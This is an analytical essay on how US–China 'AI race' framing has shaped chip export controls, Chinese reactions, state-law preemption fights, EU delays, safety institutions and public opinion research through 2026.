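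On chips, by contrast, Phenomenal World (2025) judges that American restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In May 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to the best American ones and attractive to countries that Western suppliers exclude. In August, after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its chips, which the company denied, UTS expected China to ban official purchases and push harder for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

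China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the US export controls probably strengthened an existing policy. China was also responding to an action rather than to talk, and any government that lost access to a vital supply would look for another, whatever the seller said about a race. Race framing had an indirect effect here, by helping to persuade Washington to impose the controls.

### How Chinese commentators read the slowdown debate

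In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI progress, but only by as much as the American lead over China allowed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that the United States had to stay ahead. Experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, thought both sides wanted to contain China, though Americans could see the dispute as one between caution and speed.

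Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Qi that American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving fast: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called talk of a slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. Two days earlier, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) had quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said safety was in danger of being "pushed aside" in Washington because of the fear of China catching up.

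The Global Times chooses its experts, and their published remarks may not reflect what Chinese leaders think in private. But the Foreign Ministry took a similar line, condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to the slowdown debate. A proposal to slow down while keeping China behind may not build trust, because it gives Chinese officials little reason to expect restraint that would benefit them too. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, although OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement learning run the month before.

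### The case for calling it a race

People who defend race framing reply that the competition is real and that denying it won't end it. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among companies and the other between the superpowers. Even Bauschard, a critic of the race narrative, agrees that the two countries have conflicting interests and that the United States needs defenses against Chinese drones and cyberattacks. The contest is also close by some measures. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

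Defenders also argue that governments respond to what a rival can do, whatever its leaders say. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* reports that advocates of racing commonly claim China would race regardless of American policy, so restraint would gain nothing. Some Cold War research supports their doubts about a spiral. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, whose studies in the 1970s found that the United States had not instigated an arms race with the Soviet Union. It also cites Colin Gray, who traced arms competitions to each country's particular circumstances. War on the Rocks cites three Cold War studies prompted by worries that the action-reaction idea had badly distorted American arms policy.

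Wohlstetter also argued that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, which were too high during the missile gap, were usually too low afterward. This supports the argument that a country reluctant to name a competitor may prepare too late. China's public plans may be falsely reassuring, since a major project can be left out of public plans, as the Manhattan Project was.

In a 2024 essay discussed by Rendall and colleagues, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of AI is itself a reason to race, because a healthy lead would give the United States time to spend on alignment and the strength to negotiate an international safety regime. A dispute about the transition to AGI also recurs across the essays in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous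 than the race, getting through it quickly could be safer.

Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if many things went right. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and then either accept American terms or lose a war with an acceptable level of damage. The US government would have to use its lead to improve safety, which the current administration has shown little interest in. A monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator in the United States.

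Bauschard objects that "lead" is too vague to guide preparation. One country might have the best model while another has more robots in its factories, and a model's higher test score doesn't give a country a fleet of drones. A lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if one can attack power grids and the other can't detect the attack. A government can name that specific threat and prepare for it without telling the public that one country will win AI and the others will lose.

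The defenders are right that competition would continue without the word "race", and the Chinese push for chips fits their view that states respond to actions. The claim that China would race to AGI whatever the United States did has much less support. China had a motive to race and had heard years of American warnings, yet it put most of its effort into applying AI across the economy. It might change course, particularly if its leaders come to believe that superintelligence is near, but they would then be responding to events that American policy can influence.

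### Whether race framing speeds progress

Race framing speeds AI development mainly by making money and permission easier to get. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The software company Palantir, which warned that America's adversaries would own AI if America did not, won military contracts worth up to $10 billion. Scale AI, whose chief executive gave Congress a similar warning, won a $249 million contract in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the American AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to argue for policies from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* concludes that the framing earns American AI companies "patronage" from their own government and potentially from others.

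These sums are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are investing in AI and data centers, much of it to win customers. Palantir and Scale AI might also have won their contracts without warning about China. The race framing probably has more influence on how quickly governments approve projects and whether they regulate the companies, but it is hard to say how much this has sped up AI.

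It could also slow progress. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models, though they also encourage investment in domestic chips. If China builds its own chips and software to replace American ones, engineers in the two countries will duplicate much of each other's work. Secrecy prevents researchers from learning from one another's results.

Safety research suffers more than commercial development when American and Chinese researchers don't cooperate. A frontier company can keep building better models without Chinese partners, but researchers in both countries would benefit from comparing accidents and ways to prevent them. The international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on a trade blacklist. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke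 describe both decisions as obstacles to cooperation. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy and to divert time and money from alignment. On this evidence, race framing probably speeds AI development in the United States and slows joint work on safety, though nobody has measured the two effects together.

### The effect on researchers of Chinese origin

Race framing can also push scientists out of the country that is trying to win. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney examines how American coverage of the "AI arms race" draws on older hostility toward Asian people. McInerney analyzed the language of articles collected through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023. Some presented the competition as a clash between civilizations. In July 2023, for instance, an American general contrasted the "moral compass" of a Judeo-Christian society with that of other societies. McInerney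 also found old stereotypes of Asian people as untrustworthy users of technology, and argues that arms-race rhetoric makes Chinese people in America look like agents of the Chinese state.

McInerney connects this suspicion to the China Initiative, a US Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. McInerney also recalls the 1982 killing of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, by men who blamed Japanese carmakers for the loss of American jobs. The study is a close reading of selected articles, and its search terms included "AI arms race", so it can't show how common such language is or how it affects readers.

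Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied the China Initiative in *Caught in the Crossfire*. They tracked scientists' affiliations across more than 2.3 million papers and found a steady increase in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States back to China. They also surveyed 1,300 Chinese-origin scientists with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Many described fear and anxiety that led them to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants.

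The study covers science in general, and better jobs in China may account for some of the moves. The Initiative also arose from worries about trade and espionage that went well beyond AI. Still, treating Chinese scientists as a security threat appears to have driven away some of the talent the United States needs to compete, and to have sent part of it to China.

### The September 2026 incident channel

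Competition has not prevented the US and Chinese governments from cooperating. In mid-September 2026, Trump was still declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Less than two weeks later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both governments' announcements. The announcements are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". Both set the next exchange for November.

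Economic officials had already discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The announcements did not define an AI incident, require either country to report one, or limit how fast either may develop AI.

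Such a channel requires much less trust than a slowdown. Neither government has to give up a lead to use it, and both gain if a call prevents them from mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar arrangements during the Cold War. They opened a hotline in 1963, and the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, while both countries kept building more weapons.

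## How race framing shapes laws, institutions and research funding

AI laws may slow companies a little, unlike the US–China incident channel, and their American opponents argue that slowing American companies helps China. This argument is older than the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Since 2025, presidents and members of Congress have repeatedly used the argument against AI rules, with mixed success.

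### The argument in the Senate, 2023–2024

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted statements from the 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values and interests. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism". At least ten of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach finds that industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators adopted them, often without the original caveats.

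Witnesses used AI nationalism to argue for light rules. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia asked senators to balance concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, whose company detects deepfakes, warned against copying China's state-driven rules and contrasted them with America's market-driven tradition. Only Dally's remark is race framing in the strict sense, since Gupta was talking about national values rather than who would finish first. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, pointed instead to competition between companies. He said a pause wasn't going to happen because they were in a "gold rush".

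Leach's study shows which arguments senators heard, but not which ones changed their minds. Leach picked representative quotations and did not count how often each idea came up or follow what the senators did next. Some witnesses also asked for regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

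### From "dominance" to a ban on state laws

President Trump began his second term by revoking Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with this policy.

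The race claim thus became a standard for judging existing rules. An official could still defend a safety measure on national security grounds, because the policy listed national security among the purposes of AI dominance. But the order did not direct officials to estimate the harm that dropping a measure might cause.

In March, companies sent the White House proposals for an AI plan. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of state rules risked "undermining America's leadership position". On May 22, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban.

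The Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money, and Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version. Blackburn then withdrew her support, saying the deal would leave children and artists unprotected. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties also objected. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That vote shows the limits of the race argument. The lopsided count exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once the ban had clearly failed. The senators still wanted to beat China, and at the May hearing both Cruz and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had said that they wanted to win. But many did not believe that state laws against deepfakes or harm to children would decide the contest.

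Three weeks later, the administration tried to get a similar result through federal funding. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) declares that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance", and compares this to the race to the moon. It recommends that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025) treats this as the return of the failed ban. The plan also promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but doesn't explain how to distinguish them from burdensome ones.

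The administration also gave a reason for light regulation that did not depend on competition with China. The plan quotes Vice President JD Vance's objection that onerous rules "unfairly benefit incumbents". The race claim may therefore have added urgency to a policy the administration wanted anyway.

### Later attempts to override state laws

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They failed, and on December 11 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order again linked American leadership to "dominance across many domains". DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) summarizes the order's argument that a patchwork of state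 laws could be burdensome and harm the innovation that global leadership requires.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on pressure. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws conflicted with the president's policy. This pressure can work even if the government never sues or withholds money, because a state legislator may drop a bill to avoid the risk.

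The administration also opposed individual bills. In 2026, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator.

Other states went ahead with frontier safety laws after the Senate removed the ten-year ban. California's and New York's took shape in the second half of 2025, and Illinois has since adopted one. The ban would probably have blocked much of this legislation.

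By June 2026, members of Congress were offering federal rules in exchange for overriding state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

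The sponsors' claims were milder than the language of 2025. Obernolte said the draft would help the country continue "to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would meet AI's challenges without "smothering American innovation". Neither goal requires another country to lose. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would prevent states from responding to new harms while Congress stalled.

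The stronger language returned in September 2026, when Amodei and others called for slower progress. *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump, when asked whether he would support slowing down, gave China as the reason not to. Like Treasury Secretary Bessent and Speaker Johnson before him, Trump treated staying ahead as the overriding aim.

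Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft Senate bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI. But they could not act quickly. By late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks that the new Congress could pass a federal standard, though the patchwork of state laws will remain.

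### Pauses on rules

Several of these proposals would have imposed fixed-duration pauses on rules while AI development continued. Europe has also adopted pauses of this kind.

| Proposal | Rules that would wait | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House budget bill, May 2025 | Most state AI laws | 10 years | The Senate removed it |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Most state AI laws, with more exceptions | 5 years | Blackburn withdrew |
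| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | State laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Congress has not passed it |
| EU delay for high-risk uses | Duties for AI in areas such as hiring and credit | 16 months | EU lawmakers agreed to it |
| EU delay for regulated products | Duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 12 months | EU lawmakers agreed to it |

European leaders also worry about falling behind. In April 2025, the European Commission said it aimed to make the EU a global leader in AI. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked it to pause the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, for two years. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026.

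Competition was one reason for the delay. Another was that the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies need to work out how to comply. The Commission first proposed that the duties begin some months after the standards were ready, or by a final date if they were not. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, December 2027 and August 2028, so that companies could plan, even though those dates might not match when the standards were ready.

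The EU delay gives a particular group of people time to finish a particular job. The House bill set no deadline for a national law to replace the American ban, and the ban would have continued even if Congress had done nothing, although supporters could argue that Congress might have used the ten years to write one. The European delay also matters less to the race between frontier companies, because duties for developers of general-purpose models, which these companies build, began to apply in August 2025.

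### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the bargain behind these policies the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri sums it up as "win first, tidy up later" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation causes serious delay, and getting ahead brings more security than danger. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, but the evidence against them varies in strength.

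Abiri's main evidence on whether leads last is a comparison of the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. The American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

These percentages need some translation. The site rates models roughly as chess players are rated, and a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of votes equal to

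1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The best models' ratings rose from around 1,250 to nearly 1,400 over this period, while the American lead shrank from about 106 points to 23. People would have preferred the American answer about 65 percent of the time in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025. The gap did shrink, but the percentages depend on where the rating scale starts.

Newer data show that the gap did not keep closing. The Stanford AI Index, Abiri's source for the earlier figures, puts it at 2.7 percent in its 2026 edition. Finke's estimate of seven months also suggests that Chinese companies are still behind. Abiri cites even sharper drops on standard tests, including one from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. However, the best models were already close to the highest achievable score, so the gap had to shrink even if one model remained much better at harder work.

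The best case for a lasting American lead rests more on compute and money than on test scores. The United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that these advantages have not produced a lasting lead in capability, partly because the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years. But a country with more compute can run more copies of an equally good model, which would matter greatly if those copies do research. The RAND researcher Lennart Heim, Abiri's source for the compute figure, concludes that America's real advantage is something other than its models.

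Abiri also accepts that a lead can be valuable even if it doesn't last for decades. If a single year of superiority allowed a country to secure its power grids or achieve a breakthrough in defense, it might be rational to give up some safety to gain that year. The disagreement is then about what a country could do with a short lead.

Some rules clearly slow innovation. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, by one estimate that Abiri cites, and small banks bore the heaviest burden. In AI, Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while Chinese regulators assessed it. Finke estimates that the whole American lead in AI is only slightly longer than that.

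Abiri's example of the ERNIE Bot delay is good evidence that China regulates too. In 2023, China adopted binding rules on generative AI, including security assessments, though it dropped a stricter licensing plan from the draft, apparently to help its companies. In January 2025, David Sacks nonetheless wrote on X that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" An American rule helps China only if it delays American companies more than China's rules delay Chinese ones.

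Abiri's evidence that rules can speed innovation comes mostly from other industries. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision won approval 40 percent faster and found it easier to raise money, although stronger companies may have been more likely to take part. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law let the regulator charge fees and hire more reviewers. This shows that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but not that drugs reach patients sooner with review than without it. A survey that Abiri presents as evidence about AI asked investors about digital assets. Abiri also cites IBM's faster data checks, but these came from standards that the company adopted itself.

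None of this measures how much a safety law slows a frontier company. The duties in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, such as publishing a safety framework, would take little time compared with training a model. A law that required government approval before each release could delay a company by months if the regulator had too few staff. The assumption that safety rules slow companies down may therefore be right about some rules, but it is weak as a general claim.

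The assumption that speed brings security draws on an old idea in international relations, that a much stronger country deters attacks and seldom has to fight. A country with better AI could also find weaknesses in its own computer systems before an enemy does. Abiri responds that fast, lightly regulated development spreads dangers that no lead can contain. These include cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, help with biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody controls. If American companies build such capabilities and rivals copy them within months, the United States soon faces the same dangers from others.

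This objection is strongest for rules that protect the lead. A government that wants to stay ahead should want companies to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copies them gains the lead at almost no cost. It should also want to know whether its own AI is reliable before its armed forces use it. Other rules, such as limits on the use of AI in hiring, have little effect on military security, so the race argument gives no good reason for or against them.

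### What race framing has helped to win

Race framing can therefore support some government action as well as oppose it. It helped win the export controls on chips. In 2022, Congress approved about $52 billion for American chipmaking and chip research, and supporters cited competition with China. Abiri notes that some of them argued in the same debate that heavy-handed rules would weaken the country's edge.

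The AI Action Plan has the same mixture of deregulation and safety and security measures. In it, the White House calls for stricter enforcement of export controls, high-security data centers for the armed forces, and investment in biosecurity. It also wants better ways to test AI, research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and government evaluations of the security risks in frontier models. Safety advocates had asked for several of these measures for other reasons.

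Companies also used the frame this way. In its comments on the plan, Anthropic supported the goal of American dominance and asked federal agencies to build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". An official who might have rejected this request as a burden on companies could accept it as a way to keep up with China.

Race framing changes what the US government tests for. The Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI, to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones and were easier to hijack. These findings help buyers but reveal little about the dangers of the more capable American models.

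Measures that hold a rival back can also make cooperation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The News International that because Americans have linked export controls with safety, China is reluctant to discuss either. Race framing generally seems to favor rules that burden a rival or protect a lead over rules that would slow American companies, even if the latter would reduce the danger more.

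### Regulators, standards and safety research

The clearest change to a safety institution came in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had opened under Biden to test models and write guidance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of its earlier work, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The department told CAISI to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance in international standards.

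CAISI's work changed less than its name. It remained the companies' main contact for voluntary testing and continued to study risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so Washington's rivalry with China does not fully explain the move from "safety" to "security". The White House had begun by removing Biden's testing rules, but in June 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, which Roll Call mentions in its account of the House draft.

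The U.S. AI Safety Institute had little money even before the race language reached its height. For fiscal year 2024, Congress gave it up to $10 million, less than 0.01 percent of that year's private investment in American AI. Britain had promised £100 million for the team that became its institute. The 2025 orders therefore can't have caused the small American budget, though lawmakers who thought the country was in a race could have spent much more on testing if they had considered it part of winning.

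The effects on research are harder to trace. In 2025, the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. The request largely spared AI, and Congress rejected most of the cut. The request suggests that the race with China protected AI research while other science lost favor, but the totals don't show how much of the AI money would have gone to safety. Grants for building more capable models and grants for understanding their failures can both count as support for American leadership.

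Standards work has faced a different kind of pressure, which had little to do with speed. The Action Plan told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main federal guide to managing AI risks, which the administration presented as a defense of free speech. International work has moved slowly. Abiri argues that governments in a race avoid binding limits, and notes that the only firm commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, signed by the United States, China and others at the first global AI safety summit, was to meet again. But governments often begin with weak declarations even when they aren't racing, so the example is only suggestive.

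Race framing may harm slow work, such as writing standards and training inspectors, by making its future uncertain. People who do this work need to expect that their institution will exist in several years, and a state has less reason to hire AI experts if Congress may soon override its laws. However, a House draft that would override state laws could reduce the uncertainty at the federal level. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would write existing federal AI programs into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close them or change their purpose.

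## What surveys and text studies show about race and pause messages

Politicians who oppose AI laws combine race framing with arguments about cost, innovation and federal power, so it is hard to tell from a vote how much the race framing mattered. Survey experiments can isolate its effect, but the evidence from them is limited, especially on pauses.

### An experiment on arms race messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, and published the results in January 2019. One chapter, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes an experiment with four groups of about 500 people.

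All participants first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Three of the groups then read a short news article. Finally, all participants rated the statement that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsens the arms race. They also rated the statement that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this means giving up some advantages.

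| Article | Support for military investment | Support for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China (quoting a senior National Security Council official) | Little change | Little change |
| An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war (quoting Elon Musk) | Fell by 27 percent | Little change |
| The same warning, with a plea to use AI for the good of all (quoting Stephen Hawking) | Little change | Little change |

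The chapter doesn't explain what the 27 percent is a percentage of, so the size of the one clear effect is uncertain. Two articles carried the same warning about war, but only the one quoting Musk changed people's answers. The difference could be due to the speaker, the wording or chance.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of race framing, because even the group given no article had just read that an arms race was beginning. The call to stay ahead of China may have had little effect because it repeated what all participants had already read.

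On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. GovAI reports that readers of the Musk article were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. But its *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.12 for that group and −0.06 for the group given no article, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

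*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer experiment, which tested policies instead of messages. Researchers surveyed people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents judged packages of policies on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The features of each package varied at random (a conjoint design), so that researchers could see how much each feature mattered. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulation. In general, they preferred safety to innovation, and international governance to national. The experiment can't show whether a message about a race would change these preferences, but it suggests that people who use race framing against regulation would have to change many people's views.

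### An experiment on state legislators

Legislators may respond differently from the public. In a late 2021 experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random. The control email gave basic information about the think tank. The others offered either a story or expert information, and emphasized either economic and geopolitical issues or social and ethical ones. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the material, signed up for a webinar, or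 attended one.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), which reports the full results, found that stories increased engagement by 34 percent and expert information increased it by 28 percent, compared with the control email. Legislators in both parties were as interested in the ethical emails as in the economic ones. Competition with China therefore doesn't seem to have drawn unusual interest, although the comparison combined it with other economic themes. The experiment measured interest, not support, so a legislator who clicked on a story about China could still vote for a strict AI law.

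### How often writers describe AI as a competition

*Mainframes* (2020), a study by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between governments or companies. This included military language ("arms race"), historical comparisons ("Sputnik moment"), contests over territory, contests over resources ("battle for talent") and other rivalries. The category is broader than race framing, since companies can compete for talent without AI development having a winner.

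CSET also sorted the articles by whether the writer or speaker used the frame to urge a change, used it to explain the world, or criticized it. Explanation was the most common purpose. The Americans who most often used the frame to urge change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

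A year later, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) published a larger count, *Contending Frames*. They searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. The competition frame appeared 1,702 times. In 2020, it appeared in 1.3 percent of AI articles, about as often as the study's three other frames combined (killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush). More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four. The competition frame's share again peaked in 2015, then leveled off.

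These numbers depend heavily on the search rule. Imbrie and colleagues counted an article if a mention of AI came within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry". This rule would miss many sentences about beating China and could wrongly count an advertisement for a student "AI competition". Three press release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) accounted for about 30 percent of the uses, which suggests that many of the uses may have come from company marketing.

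Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used a looser rule that counted any article with a relevant keyword anywhere in it. By this measure, 69 percent of the New York Times articles that mentioned AI between 2017 and 2019 used the competition frame. This rule includes articles that mention competition only in passing, but the strict rule probably misses a good deal of race framing.

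Trends are more informative than totals because each count applies the same rule over time. Schiff found that the competition frame rose from almost none of Congress members' tweets about AI in early 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019, while the ethics frame grew faster, to about half. All of these counts end before the six-month pause letter of 2023 and the Trump administration's talk of "dominance", so they can't show how common race framing is now.

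### What FrameWorks tested

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested ways of explaining AI to Americans. Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't conscious in the way humans are. It also recommends explaining how people's choices and biased data can lead AI to harm particular communities.

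The research involved 8,255 people, most of them in three online surveys of 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions, while a control group read nothing. The messages were about how AI works and bias in AI, so the surveys tested neither race framing nor pauses.

In focus groups and interviews, participants who had argued that AI might one day "take over" seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious. FrameWorks Institute considers this helpful because it lets people concentrate on harms they feel able to control. But fear of losing control of AI is one of the main reasons people give for a pause. A message that builds support for rules on biased AI might therefore weaken support for a pause, though these surveys did not measure that.

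The people in the three surveys had volunteered for online panels that reward members for taking part, and FrameWorks Institute did not weight their answers to match the population. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups, but the effects might be larger or smaller in the general US population.

### How wording changes the polls

Pollsters who ask only about the speed of AI development get similar answers. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent chose "too quickly" and 8 percent "too slowly". Among Democrats, 76 percent chose "too quickly", compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent gave the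 same answer in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May.

Answers about China vary much more. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, only 43 percent of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important. Most of this difference probably comes from which responses each figure includes. Another 34 percent told Pew that leadership was somewhat important, which brings the total to 77 percent.

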